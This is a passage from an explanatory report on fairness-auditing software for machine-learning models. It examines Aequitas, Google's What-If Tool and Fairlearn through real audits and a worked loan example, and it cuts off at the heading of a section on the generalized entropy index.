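Before releasing Aequitas, Saleiro and colleagues asked data scientists and policymakers to try it on real projects. Both groups complained that there were too many metrics and no guidance on which ones fitted their problem. The researchers then worked with policymakers on a *fairness tree*, a diagram that uses questions about a decision to identify suitable metrics.

One question in the tree is whether the organisation will act on the model's predictions, and another is whether its actions will help people or hurt them. The second is a plain way of asking whether false negatives or false positives matter more. Following the researchers' rule of thumb, the answer leads to false positive and false discovery rates for punishment, and to false negative and false omission rates (the share of those left out who needed help) for help. An organisation that cares only about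 who is on the list, and not about mistakes, can use the two selection checks instead.

The choice of metric also depends on how many people a programme can reach. If it can help only a tiny share of those in need, nearly everyone in need is a false negative in every group, so Saleiro and colleagues drop the false negative rate and keep the false omission rate. They applied this reasoning in three audits of real projects.

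| Project | Who the programme could reach | What it offered | Error rates the audit focused on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recidivism | 150 of about 400,000 people | Help to prevent a return to the criminal justice system | False omission |
| HIV care | 10% of patients | Help to stay in treatment | False omission and false negative |
| Policing | 10% of officers | Training, counselling and other programmes | False discovery and false omission |

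The police project needed one metric of each kind, presumably because officers have reason to object to being flagged by mistake, and the public has reason to object when an officer who should be flagged is not.

### The recidivism audit

The recidivism project was for a large American city that wanted to help people who cycle repeatedly through its courts and jails. The researchers built several hundred models to predict who would return within six months, and chose the one that was most accurate for the 150 people it ranked as most likely to return. It was right for 73% of them, compared with 43% for the city's existing method, which ranked people by how often they had recently been in the system, and 4.4% for a random choice.

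The false omission rate was 5.6% for African Americans, 4.4% for Hispanics and 3.5% for whites. Saleiro and colleagues used whites as the reference group. The first row of the table below gives their comparison, and the other rows repeat it with each of the other two groups as the reference.

| Reference group | African American | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 5.6/3.5 = 1.600 | 4.4/3.5 = 1.257 | 1 |
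| Hispanic | 5.6/4.4 = 1.273 | 1 | 3.5/4.4 = 0.795 |
| African American | 1 | 4.4/5.6 = 0.786 | 3.5/5.6 = 0.625 |

At τ = 0.8, every comparison in the table fails, so the model fails on race whichever group is the reference. Some of the comparisons fail only narrowly. If the auditor relaxes τ to 0.75, the accepted range becomes 0.75 to 1.33, and the result depends on the reference group. With whites as the reference, the ratio for African Americans is 1.6, so the model still fails. With Hispanics as the reference, the ratios for both other groups fall within the range, so the model passes even though its errors are the same.

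The researchers' other figures suggest that the default setting would have chosen a reference group other than whites. African Americans made up 33% of the 150 people selected, and the model selected 0.055% of all African Americans in the data, which implies that there were about 90,000 of them. The same calculation gives about 54,000 whites (10% of the list and a selection rate of 0.028%), so whites were not the largest group, which is the one the default uses.

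The model can hardly affect the false omission rate in this project. The programme reaches only 150 people out of 400,000, so a group's false omission rate is almost the same as its base rate, the share of the group who return. To bring the African American rate down to 1.25 times the white rate, the programme would have to select about 1,100 more African Americans who were going to return. No model could pass this check with 150 places, however fairly it filled them.

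The false negative rate has the opposite problem. About 99% of the people who returned were not on the list, whatever their race, so the ratios would be close to 1 and almost any model would pass. The true positive rate, which is the share of returning people who had been offered help, is more informative here. If the model was right about 73% of the people it selected in each group, it found roughly 0.7% of the African Americans who returned and 0.6% of the whites, a ratio of about 1.2 in favour of African Americans. This is a rough estimate because the 73% may not hold within each group, but it points in the opposite direction from the published audit.

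Saleiro and colleagues also report, without giving figures, that the city's existing method was more biased than the model on both false omissions and false discoveries. The difference in false omissions must have been small, because even a list containing only African Americans would change their false omission rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. The two methods could differ a lot on false discoveries, because that rate depends only on the people selected. But only about 15 of the 150 people selected were white, so a single mistake would change the white rate by almost seven percentage points.

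### The HIV and police audits

The HIV project used the records of about 1,600 clinic patients to predict who would drop out of care. The researchers compared their model with rules meant to imitate an expert's judgement.

| False omission rate | Expert rules | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 10% | 8.9% |
| Women | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Ratio, men to women | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| White patients | 10.7% | 8.6% |
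| African-American patients | 7.7% | 7.2% |
| Ratio, white to African American | 1.39 | 1.19 |

Saleiro and colleagues conclude that the biases are much more pronounced in the expert rules than in the model. The ratios support this for race, where the rules fall outside the usual tolerance and the model falls within it. They don't support it for sex. The model misses fewer men and fewer women than the rules do, but it still misses men about one and a half times as often as women. The audit also found a relatively high false negative rate among patients aged 18 to 25, a high-risk group in that city.

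In the police project, a department wanted to identify officers at risk of a harmful encounter with the public. The audit covered gender, race and marital status, and the clearest finding was that the model had a higher false discovery rate for divorced officers. Few people would expect marital status to matter in a police audit, and Aequitas reported the disparity only because somebody had included that column.

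From the three projects, Saleiro and colleagues conclude that many of the models were biased but that the methods already in use were mostly much more biased. Comparing the two is a good idea, since a city that rejects a biased model will usually go on using something else. However, they published too few numbers to establish the general claim.

### Who runs the audit, and when

Saleiro and colleagues designed Aequitas for data scientists and policymakers. Data scientists would use it to compare the disparities of candidate models before choosing one. If the table has a column that identifies the model, the command-line and Python versions can audit many candidates in one run. Policymakers would run it before accepting a finished system and at intervals afterwards, because a model that was fair at launch may become less fair as the population changes.

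The web application was meant for the second kind of user, who may not write code. It had served about 1,300 people by the time of the 2018 paper. An agency that doesn't want to upload personal records to a public website can install and run the same application on its own computer.

The researchers thought the main obstacle was getting data scientists and policymakers to work together regularly. Data scientists did not routinely study the ethical effects of biased models, and policymakers lacked the technical background to make specific design decisions. Choosing the columns, categories and reference groups requires knowledge from both groups. For example, a policymaker may know that young adults in a city are at particular risk, while a data scientist knows whether the records include age and how many young adults they cover.

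### Aequitas Flow and maintenance

For its first years, Aequitas only measured disparities. On 30 January 2024, Saleiro and colleagues released version 1.0.0, which added a large component, Aequitas Flow, that also tries to reduce them. Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024) describe it as a complete pipeline for experiments. It includes 11 datasets and 15 methods, some of which are ordinary learning algorithms and others ways to make models fairer. As in AI Fairness 360, the fairness methods work before, during or after training. Those that work after training set a separate cut-off for each group, for instance so that every group has a false positive rate of 10%.

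An experiment trains models with automatically varied settings, from one per method in the smallest preset to 100 per method in the largest. Aequitas then audits each model and plots its fairness against its performance. The plot marks the *Pareto frontier*, the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other. It also highlights the model with the best trade-off.

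Jesus and colleagues built Aequitas Flow because they found AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, another open-source fairness library, awkward for experiments. Users of either library needed other packages to split their data and tune their models, and AI Fairness 360's methods didn't all work the same way. By the researchers' own comparison, Aequitas Flow still doesn't support models that predict a quantity, such as an income, instead of a yes or no, while both other libraries do.

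The new pipeline depends on the user's choice of attribute even more than the audit does, because the standard experiment in the README takes a single sensitive column, while an audit can cover many. If that column is sex, the experiment highlights the model with the best trade-off between performance and fairness to men and women. That model may treat older and younger people very differently, and the auditor would have to audit it separately on age to find out.

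Development has been slow since then. In May 2026, the package page of Saleiro and colleagues still offered version 1.0.0. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, listed 59 open issues and a change to the code repository on 16 January 2026. The repository was not archived. A check in August 2025 had found no changes and no activity on issues in the previous 90 days. It also found 43 known security vulnerabilities, probably in the outside packages that Aequitas uses. An organisation should look into these vulnerabilities before running the web application on a machine with personal records.

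## The What-If Tool: slicing by features the user picks

AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas compute fairness metrics from a table of decisions and outcomes. Google's What-If Tool also needs the model. The user connects a trained model and a sample of data, then studies the model through charts, menus and sliders. Because the tool can run the model, the user can also change one person's record and see the new score, which is impossible with only a table of past decisions.

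### What the user loads

To use the What-If Tool in TensorBoard, Google's dashboard for people who train models, the user enters the address of a running model and the path to a data file, according to TensorFlow's *Model Understanding with the What-If Tool Dashboard*. In a notebook, a document that mixes text with working code, the user can instead supply any Python function that takes records and returns predictions. The tool uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with many kinds of model.

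*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a design that keeps the data for its charts in the memory of the user's own computer. This protects sensitive records but limits how much data the tool can handle, which on an ordinary laptop was about 100,000 table rows or 2,000 small images. The designers had hoped that journalists and activists would use the tool, but few of them have a trained model and a dataset, and most users turned out to be data scientists, product managers and computer science students.

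For a model that makes yes-or-no decisions, the tool has three tabs:

- *Datapoint Editor* shows each person as a dot, which the user can arrange and colour by any column, open and edit.
- *Performance & Fairness* shows the model's accuracy and mistakes, for everybody or for separate groups, and lets the user move the thresholds.
- *Features* shows how the values of each column are distributed.

### A fairness check on the census demo

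The standard example is a model that predicts whether a person in American census data from 1994 earned more than $50,000. *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, from PAIR, the Google research group behind the tool, explains this example. The model was trained on about 30,000 records with 14 features each, and the user loads 5,000 other records into the tool.

The user opens the Performance & Fairness tab and picks the column with the true outcome, "Over-50K", from a menu. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model is wrong about 18% of people, made up of 10% false positives and 8% false negatives. These are percentages of everyone in the data, not the false positive and false negative rates that the other toolkits report. In the lending table, false negatives are 15% of all women and 9% of all men, but the false negative rates are 25% and 12.5%. Someone who mistook the percentages of all women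 and men for the rates would underestimate the gap between the sexes.

Next, the user chooses "sex" in a menu labelled "Slice by". The tool makes one *slice* for each value in the column and shows each slice's accuracy and confusion matrix. The model predicts a high income for 28% of men and 10% of women, and it is more accurate for women.

The model's higher accuracy for women doesn't mean that it serves them better. Far fewer women than men in these data earned over $50,000, so predicting a low income for a woman is usually correct. If 10% of the women were high earners, a model that predicted a low income for every woman would be 90% accurate but would miss every high earner among them. A user could see these errors in the confusion matrix but not in the accuracy figure.

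The user can choose a second feature from another menu. With sex and race selected, the tool shows a slice for each combination, such as Black women. In the lending example, slicing by sex and age would show the women under 25, whom a standard Aequitas report leaves out. The largest slices come first, but the user can sort by accuracy to group the slices with the lowest accuracy together. The tool shows slices side by side and doesn't require a reference group.

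Slices that combine features soon become small. Over 3,300 of the 5,000 people in the demo are men and over 4,200 are white. If the share of women is the same in every race, there are at most about 270 women who aren't white, spread across all the other racial categories. Wexler and colleagues don't list a test of statistical significance among the performance measures, so the user has to judge whether a gap in a small slice could be due to chance.

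### Beyond two columns, and beyond the model's inputs

The tool has no third menu, so the user can't directly slice by sex, race and age together. As in Aequitas, the user can work around this by adding a column that combines two attributes, such as sex and race, and slicing by that column and age.

Google PAIR's *Adding Non-Input Features To Perform Subgroup Analysis* explains that the What-If Tool can slice results by columns the model doesn't use, as long as the data include them. Its example is a model that predicts from photographs whether celebrities are smiling. The model receives only the image, but the data also include labels for whether each person looks young or male, so the user can slice by both. Similarly, a lender that keeps race out of its model can still audit the model by race if it has data on applicants' race.

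The added columns may be crude. The photographs have a "Young" label but no "Old" label, so the demo counts everyone not labeled "Young" as old. It also counts everyone not labeled "Male" as female. Google PAIR warns about both assumptions, which affect every comparison by age or sex in the demo.

The tool also doesn't distinguish protected attributes from other columns. In *Building ML models for everyone*, Robinson (2019) demonstrates the fairness features on house prices, slicing houses by whether they have an attached garage.

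### Cost ratios and thresholds

The tool can choose a threshold if the user first says how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. Google PAIR's *Relationship Between Cost Ratio and Thresholds* calls this the *cost ratio*. At the default of 1, the two are equally bad, and the tool looks for the most accurate threshold. For a model that decides who needs intensive care, the ratio should probably be below 1, because missing a patient who needs it is worse than admitting one who doesn't.

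If scores were exact probabilities, the best threshold would follow from the cost ratio *c*. Consider an applicant who will repay with probability *p*. Approving this person risks a false positive, with an expected cost of *c* × (1 − *p*), and refusing risks a false negative, with an expected cost of *p*. Approval is cheaper when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*).

This gives a threshold of 0.5 for a cost ratio of 1 and 0.67 for a cost ratio of 2. In the census demo, the tool sets the thresholds at 0.40 and 0.77. Either the model's scores aren't exact probabilities or the search has partly fitted chance patterns in these 5,000 records. Google PAIR advises checking the threshold on a larger test set, if there is one.

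The user can then apply one of five strategies, which set the thresholds for all slices at once.

| Strategy | What it aims for |
|---|---|
| Single threshold | The lowest total cost with the same threshold for everybody |
| Group thresholds | The lowest cost in each slice separately |
| Demographic parity | Similar selection rates |
| Equal opportunity | Similar true positive rates |
| Equal accuracy | Similar shares of correct predictions |

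Demographic parity is another name for AI Fairness 360's statistical parity. To reach it, the tool tries many possible thresholds for one slice, finds the threshold in every other slice that comes closest to the same selection rate, and keeps the set with the lowest total cost. In the census demo, this has a large effect:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Predicted high income before | 28% | 10% |
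| Threshold after | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Predicted high income after | 16% | 16% |

The thresholds move in opposite directions because men have higher scores and higher recorded incomes on average. To lower the share of men classified as positive from 28% to 16%, the tool has to drop those who scored between 0.50 and 0.78. To raise the same share for women from 10% to 16%, it has to add women who scored as low as 0.12. This increases false negatives among men and false positives among women.

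Google PAIR asks the reader to imagine that the model decides who gets a loan. With about 3,300 men and 1,700 women in the data, roughly 400 men would lose their loans and 100 women would gain one. The total number of loans would fall from about 1,100 to 800, so the lender would reach parity mainly by refusing men, which the selection rates alone don't show.

The "group thresholds" strategy, as Wexler and colleagues define it, uses only the cost ratio, so it could just as well raise the threshold for a disadvantaged group as lower it. The strategy is easy to misread in Weinberger's *Playing with AI Fairness*, where a fictional expert would use it to lower the threshold for women to make up for biased historical data. In Google Research's *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, an earlier interactive article on lending, the most profitable pair of thresholds includes a higher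 threshold for one group, although both groups are equally likely to repay.

### Which "equal opportunity" the tool computes

Equal opportunity usually means equal true positive rates, but Wexler and colleagues word it differently. In their table of strategies, it means similar percentages of correct predictions among the people whom the model predicts as positive. Taken literally, this applies only to the people who got loans and amounts to equal false discovery rates.

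In the lending table, the false discovery rates are equal, so the model exactly meets the paper's condition. But the true positive rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, so it fails the usual condition.

Google's guidance for users supports the usual definition. Robinson says the strategy ensures an equal true positive rate across slices. Weinberger first explains it the same way, using the example of a lender that accepts 90% of creditworthy men but only 40% of creditworthy women. A later passage by Weinberger switches to the other meaning, which suggests that the two are easy to confuse. An auditor should take the button to mean equal true positive rates, and can confirm this from the confusion matrices after pressing it.

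### The nearest counterfactual

In the Datapoint Editor, the user can select a person and ask for the *nearest counterfactual*, the most similar person in the data for whom the model made the opposite prediction. In the walkthrough, the selected person is a 42-year-old who scored 0.472, just below the threshold. The only differences in the match are a slightly higher age and a different kind of job.

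"Most similar" depends on a distance that the tool calculates column by column:

- For a number, such as age, it takes the difference between the two people and divides it by the column's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values are spread.
- For a category, such as sex, the distance is 0 if the two people match. Otherwise it is the probability that two people drawn at random from the data would match.

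By default, the tool adds up these distances (the L1 norm). The user can instead choose the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared distances, which gives more weight to a large difference in a single column.

The rule for categories affects which counterfactuals the user sees. About 66% of the people in the demo are men, so two random people have the same sex with probability 0.66² + 0.34² = 0.55. A difference in sex therefore adds 0.55 to the distance. If there were 14 equally common occupations, a difference in occupation would add only 1/14, or 0.07. The search therefore tends to return somebody of the same sex in another job, even if a change of sex would also have reversed the prediction. A user who relies on these matches could easily underestimate how much the model depends on sex. TensorBoard 2.1 added the option of a custom distance function, but users have to notice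 the problem before they can use this option to fix it.

### Changing one person's recorded sex

The user can also edit a record directly. In the walkthrough, changing the 42-year-old's age to 48 raises the score to 0.510 and changes the prediction to high income. Wexler and colleagues suggest a similar test for loans, checking whether a woman would have got one if she were male.

If changing only the recorded sex reverses the decision, the model uses that column, and its value was decisive for this applicant. This doesn't show how many other women are affected. For an applicant this close to the threshold, a small change in almost any other column might also have reversed the decision.

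If the score doesn't change, the user learns even less. When a lender has removed sex from its model, editing the sex column will never change the score, but the model may still approve 70% of men and 50% of women. In Weinberger's example of how this can happen, women's work histories are more likely to have gaps of several months, for instance for maternity leave, and a model may count those gaps against them. Editing the sex column leaves the gaps in place, so the altered record describes a man with a work history more typical of a woman.

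A single edit can also mislead users about how a column affects predictions. Wexler and colleagues examined a neural network on the census data. When they raised one person's capital gains from $3,411 to $20,000, the score rose from 0.336 to 0.991. Yet this person's nearest counterfactual, whom the network predicted to be a high earner, had no capital gains. The network had learned to associate small gains, but not zero gains, with a low income.

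*Partial dependence plots* show the score over a range of values for one column. The tool can draw the plot for one person or average it over everybody in the data. An averaged plot for sex is better evidence than a single edit, but it also doesn't account for work histories and other columns that differ between men and women.

### What users found

Wexler and colleagues report three case studies. In the first, a researcher at a large technology company loaded 2,000 records to examine a model that was already in use. The partial dependence plot for one important column was flat for every record the researcher tried. A previously unnoticed bug had kept that column from reaching the model.

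In the second, an engineer compared two models that predict a patient's health measurement from an earlier one. The first model's predictions were almost always higher than the second's. Its training data turned out to have the first and last measurements swapped. The usual error figures had looked reasonable because the test data contained the same mistake.

The third is about discrimination. Students at MIT trained a model on records of more than 150,000 encounters between the Boston police and people they stopped from 2011 to 2015. The model was meant to imitate the officers' decisions on whom to search or frisk. Age, gender and race mattered, as the students expected. But for many records, the nearest counterfactual differed only in the officer, the date and the time. They concluded that the officer was the most important input, which they had not anticipated.

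Changing the officer often reversed the prediction, but the officer's ranking above race is less secure. A police force has many officers, so two random encounters rarely involve the same one, and the tool's distance measure therefore counts a change of officer as almost no change and a change of race as a much larger one. The students also concentrated on records with scores near 0.5, where small changes are most likely to reverse the prediction.

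They then sliced the data, applied the equal opportunity strategy, and concluded that white people had the most advantage and that being Asian was a significant disadvantage. This result is hard to interpret because the label in their data is whether the police searched somebody, not whether the search was justified. The true positive rate therefore measures how often the model agrees with the police about the people they searched, and a gap between groups could merely mean that the officers' decisions about one group were harder for the model to predict.

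### Can looking around reveal an unsuspected group?

None of the three studies found a badly treated group that nobody had thought of. Two found bugs, and the third found an unexpected influence on decisions while comparing groups that the students had chosen. A better example is in the launch announcement, also called *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, 2018), which mentions a Google team that sorted its examples from best to worst performance and noticed patterns among the worst. Because the team started from the errors, it didn't need to have a group in mind, but somebody had to recognise what the worst examples had in common, which is probably easier with pictures than with rows of census data.

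The tool also gives some help with choosing groups. The user has to suspect that a column matters but doesn't have to pick a value, because the tool makes a slice for each one. The Features tab can sort columns by how uneven they are. In the census demo, this puts country of birth or residence near the top, with most people from the United States and the rest spread across 40 other countries, which might lead a user to slice by country. But the tab describes the data, not the model's mistakes, so it doesn't show whether the model does badly on a group that is common in the data.

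The developers of Google's smile demo deliberately left one group out of the training data, and Google PAIR's *Take the What-If Tool for a spin!* challenges visitors to work out which one by exploring. Visitors know that a group is missing and have a list of columns to try, whereas in a real audit they would not know whether a group was missing or whether any column recorded it.

The number of views also grows quickly as the user combines columns. The census data has 14 columns, which gives 14 ways to slice by one column and 91 ways to slice by two. A patient user could open all 105 views, although some slices would look bad by chance alone. Slicing by three columns would add 364 more views, and the user would have to build each one by hand. Some early users asked Google to automate the search for subsets where a model does badly. Wexler and colleagues listed this as future work, and other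 researchers have since built such searches.

### Status and successor

Google no longer supports the What-If Tool. The notebook version, 1.8.1, dates from 12 October 2021, according to DepScope's *witwidget*, and PyPI's *witwidget* page still listed it as the latest release in November 2026. In November 2022, a developer told a user on the support forum, Google Groups' *What-If Tool*, that there were no plans to add the kind of feature the user had requested. Ecosyste.ms listed 91 open issues and dated the last code change to 11 September 2024, though Google had not archived the repository.

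Since version 2.13, TensorBoard has redirected users of the "unsupported" What-If Tool to Google's Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT) to avoid compatibility errors. TensorFlow's guide still presents the What-If Tool without mentioning this, so a newcomer could spend time trying to make it work.

LIT began as a tool for language models. Google renamed it the Learning Interpretability Tool with version 0.5 in December 2022, to reflect new features for images and tables (Wang (2022), in *[LIT v0.5 Release] Learning Interpretability Tool*). Users can slice data, edit records by hand and compare two models, according to PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*. LIT's developers say a small team is actively developing it, but its latest release, 1.3.1, came out on 20 December 2024 (Google, *lit-nlp 1.3.1*, 2024).

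## Why a disparity metric needs a group

AI Fairness 360, Aequitas and the What-If Tool all require a group or a column from the user before they compare how a model treats different people. Some of this input is unavoidable, but the developers chose to require the rest. An example with ten invented loan applicants is enough to show the difference. All ten received loans, so the lender knows who repaid, and it now tests a model on their records.

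| Applicant | Sex | Age | Unpaid debts | Repaid | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | woman | 25 or over | no | yes | approve |
| Beth | woman | under 25 | no | yes | approve |
| Cara | woman | under 25 | yes | yes | refuse |
| Dina | woman | under 25 | yes | no | refuse |
| Eve | woman | 25 or over | yes | no | refuse |
| Finn | man | 25 or over | no | yes | approve |
| Gus | man | 25 or over | no | yes | approve |
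| Hugo | man | under 25 | no | yes | refuse |
| Ivan | man | 25 or over | yes | no | refuse |
| Jack | man | 25 or over | yes | no | refuse |

The model makes two mistakes. It refuses Cara and Hugo, who both repaid.

### The number depends on the division

A statistical parity difference cannot be calculated until someone divides the applicants into groups. If the auditor divides them by sex, the model approves two of five women and two of five men, so the difference is zero. The error rates are also the same for both sexes. If the auditor divides the same ten people by age, the model approves one of four younger applicants and three of six older ones, a difference of −0.25. Among those who repaid, it refuses two of the three younger applicants and none of the three older ones.

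An auditor cannot avoid the choice by computing the difference for every possible division and reporting the largest. For any model that approves some people and refuses others, one division puts everyone approved in one group and everyone refused in the other, so the largest difference is always 1, the highest possible value. With ten applicants, four approved and six refused, that division is one of 511 ways to split them into two groups.

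### Any model with errors is "unfair" to somebody

Using error rates instead of approval rates doesn't solve this problem. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, point out that a critic could accuse any imperfect model of being unfair to the set of people it misclassified. Here that set is Cara and Hugo. The model's error rate is 100% for them and 0% for the other eight, which is the widest possible gap. If the model had wrongly refused Ann and Finn instead, the critic could have complained on their behalf. The gap is just as wide for a model that makes one mistake in a million decisions as for one that is wrong half the time.

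Kearns and colleagues compare this to overfitting, which means finding a pattern that fits the records at hand but doesn't hold for anyone else. "Cara and Hugo" is a list of two people drawn up after the model had failed them, so the lender can't use it to tell whether the next applicant belongs to the group.

The remedy is to limit the candidate groups by a rule that doesn't depend on who was misclassified. Ten people can form 1,023 groups, counting every group from one person up to all ten. If the auditor allows only groups defined by sex, age or both, there are eight: women, men, people under 25, people 25 or older, and the four combinations. None of the eight consists of just Cara and Hugo. The closest is people under 25, for whom the model is wrong in two cases out of four. The lender can check this finding on new applicants.

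Limiting the attributes isn't quite enough, however. Hugo is the only man under 25, so "men under 25" has an error rate of 100% based on one decision. Kearns and colleagues ask for fairness only towards large groups with a definite structure, and only when the dataset is large enough. They measure the richness of a list of groups by its *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of people from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. The eight groups can do this for two people, such as Ann and Beth, because "women" contains both, "men" contains neither, and each age group contains one of them. They can't do it for any three people. The full list of 1,023 groups, together with the empty group, can do it for all ten, which is why it can fit any pattern of errors. The lower the VC dimension, the fewer records an auditor needs before the measured gaps become reliable.

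This argument shows that the groups must be limited, but not that they must be limited to sex and age. The auditor could equally have chosen groups defined by shoe size.

### The data do not show which differences are wrong

Of all the columns in the table, unpaid debts produces the largest gap between two groups. The model approves four of the five applicants without unpaid debts and none of the five with them, a difference of −0.8. This is more than three times the gap for age, and the software calculates both in the same way. But few people would call the gap for unpaid debts discrimination, because only one of the five applicants with unpaid debts repaid, and a lender ought to refuse such applicants more often.

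Error rates take into account who actually repaid, but they don't separate acceptable differences from unacceptable ones. The model refuses the one person with unpaid debts who repaid (Cara), and only one of the five people without such debts who repaid (Hugo), so the false negative rates are 100% and 20%. The problem isn't limited to these ten invented records. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues applies to any two groups with different base rates, and a column that helps to predict repayment divides people into such groups. If a model's scores are calibrated and imperfect, an auditor will find some gap in average scores, among those who repaid or those who didn't, for every column that is useful for prediction, so somebody has to decide which of these columns matter.

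This decision is part of Bellamy and colleagues' definition of a protected attribute as one that divides people into groups that have parity in the benefits they receive. They presumably mean groups that *should* have parity, and they add that protected attributes vary with the application. In examples from Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment*, someone testing speech transcription software might compare speakers of a regional dialect with other speakers, or native speakers with non-native ones. Neither comparison would be an obvious choice for a loan model. In some settings a law lists the attributes to check, so legislators have made part of the decision.

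Even after the auditor has chosen an attribute and measured a disparity, the data may not show whether the disparity is unfair. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) demonstrates this with two imaginary scenarios. In both, there are two equally large groups, coded +1 and −1, and about 88% of the first and 12% of the second have a positive outcome, such as repaying a loan.

- In the first scenario, each applicant has a financial record that depends only on whether the person will repay. The most accurate score adds the applicant's group code to this record, or adds a stand-in for the group, such as the language spoken at home.
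- In the second scenario, repayment depends only on wealth, and one group is wealthier than the other. The most accurate score is simply the applicant's wealth.

In both scenarios, an applicant with score *s* repays with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2*s*)). An applicant from group +1 with a score of 2 has a 98% probability of repaying, and an applicant from group −1 with a score of 0 has a 50% probability, so a cautious lender would approve only the applicant from group +1. In the first scenario, both applicants have a financial record of 1, and the lender refuses the one from group −1 because of the group. In the second scenario, the refused applicant has less money.

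The two scenarios are constructed to have the same combined distribution of groups, scores and outcomes, so every disparity a toolkit could compute from these three columns is also the same. Seeing all the features wouldn't let an auditor tell the scenarios apart either, unless the auditor also knew what the features meant and how they caused one another. The paper advises treating a failed fairness test as a concern for someone who knows the field to investigate, not as proof of discrimination.

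So a person has to make a judgement, but they could make it before or after the calculation. An auditor can choose age and ignore unpaid debts beforehand, or software could list the gaps for every column and the auditor could then cross out unpaid debts.

### Direction and the reference group

AI Fairness 360 requires the user to specify which group is privileged, which sets the direction of the comparison. Swapping the groups reverses the sign of the gap but doesn't change which one the model approves less often. The user only has to specify that approval is the good outcome for the software to identify which group is worse off.

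A fixed reference group isn't strictly necessary either. Kearns and colleagues compare each group's rate with the rate for everybody and ignore the sign. The model approves 40% of all ten applicants, so the gap is 0.15 for the under-25s and 0.10 for those of 25 or over. These figures are smaller than the 0.25 between the two groups because each group is part of the total it is compared with. In general,

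gap to everybody = (1 − the group's share of all people) × gap to everybody else.

The under-25s are 40% of the applicants, so a gap of 0.25 between them and the other applicants shrinks to 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 when they are compared with all applicants. For a group that makes up 90% of the data, the gap to everybody is a tenth of the gap to the remaining people. Comparing each group with everybody therefore tends to give small figures for large groups.

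The newer interface of AI Fairness 360 can avoid this effect. Its *scikit-learn-Compatible API Reference* describes a function that forms every combination of the protected attributes the user provides and compares the people in each combination with everyone else. The user doesn't name a privileged group for each comparison. The need for a reference group is thus the weakest argument for user input, because the software can use everyone else as the reference.

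### What the user has to type in

A disparity metric needs a set of candidate groups, and a person has to judge which attributes matter. The toolkits divide this work between user and software in several ways, so the user doesn't necessarily have to type the groups in.

| What the user supplies | Where the candidate groups come from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups | The user's definitions | The older metrics in AI Fairness 360 |
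| A column | Each value in the column | Aequitas, the What-If Tool |
| Several protected attributes | Each combination of their values | The newer interface of AI Fairness 360 |
| A table of features | Combinations of values across the table | The bias scan in AI Fairness 360 |

The last row comes closest to an audit without groups, but the scan can still search only the groups that the columns describe, and those depend on what someone decided to record. If nobody recorded the applicants' ages, for example, the scan can't test applicants under 25 as a group.

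A developer could also build a toolkit that checks a preset list of attributes, such as sex, race and age, whenever it finds a matching column. Users would not have to specify anything, because the developer would have chosen the candidate groups. This default would often be wrong, since the right attributes vary with the application.

Fairlearn, which isn't one of the three toolkits, has the same requirement. Its main tool for comparing groups is a class called `MetricFrame`, which takes the metric, the true outcomes, the predictions and an argument called `sensitive_features`:

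```
MetricFrame(metrics=recall_score, y_true=repaid,
            y_pred=approved, sensitive_features=age)
```

Here `recall_score` is an ordinary function that computes the true positive rate from only the outcomes and predictions, without anyone's age. `MetricFrame` uses the last argument to split the applicants into groups, then applies the function to each group. For the ten applicants, the true positive rate is 4/6 = 0.67 overall, 0.33 for those under 25 and 1.00 for those 25 or over.

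This design makes clear which calculations need a group. In Fairlearn's *Metrics with Multiple Features*, the user first calls a function directly to compute a selection rate of about 19% for the whole dataset. The user adds `MetricFrame` and the sensitive features only to check whether the model harms members of particular groups. A result for the whole dataset can hide large differences between groups. In an example from Fairlearn's *Assessment*, the overall true positive rate is 0.5, but it is 0.75 in one of the four groups and zero in two others.

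Like Aequitas, Fairlearn finds the values in the column, but the user has to divide any continuous measurement into categories. Its guide gives the example of the amount of melanin in skin, which matters for face recognition and has no natural cut-offs.

### Consistency, a metric without groups

AI Fairness 360 includes some fairness metrics that take no groups, which looks like an exception to everything above. One is *consistency*, which Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, introduced to check whether a model treats similar people alike. The current formula in AI Fairness 360 is

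consistency = 1 − (1/*n*) × Σ |*d* − *m*|,

where *n* is the number of people, *d* is 1 if the model approves a person and 0 if it refuses, and *m* is the average decision among the person's nearest neighbours. The sum runs over everybody. The toolkit uses five neighbours by default, and its older code normally counts each person as one of the five. A score of 1 means that everybody gets the same decision as their neighbours.

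If the lender measures similarity by unpaid debts alone, the five applicants with debts are one another's nearest neighbours, and so are the five without. The model refuses everybody with debts, so *d* and *m* are both 0 for these five. For the five without debts, *m* is 0.8, and *d* differs from it by 0.2 for each of the four approved applicants and by 0.8 for Hugo. The differences add up to 1.6, so the consistency is 1 − 1.6/10 = 0.84.

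The consistency score reflects Hugo's refusal but not Cara's, because it doesn't use the true outcomes and Cara got the same decision as everyone else with debts.

The metric also replaces the choice of groups with a choice of what makes people similar. If sex were the only feature, a model that approved every man and refused every woman would have a perfect consistency of 1, because all of a woman's nearest neighbours would be women. This case is extreme, but the older AI Fairness 360 code finds neighbours using every feature in the dataset without first putting the columns on a common scale, so a difference of a few dollars in income would count for more than a difference in sex coded as 0 and 1. Zemel and colleagues noticed the general difficulty in earlier work on individual fairness, which took a measure of similarity as given. They write that the problem of fairness had, to some extent,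 become the problem of finding a fair measure of distance.

The formula for the metric that Zemel and colleagues published, which the older AI Fairness 360 documentation repeats, is wrong. It subtracts the sum of the neighbours' decisions instead of their average, so with five neighbours, a model that approves everybody would score 0.2 instead of 1. The toolkit's code uses the average.

### The generalized entropy index

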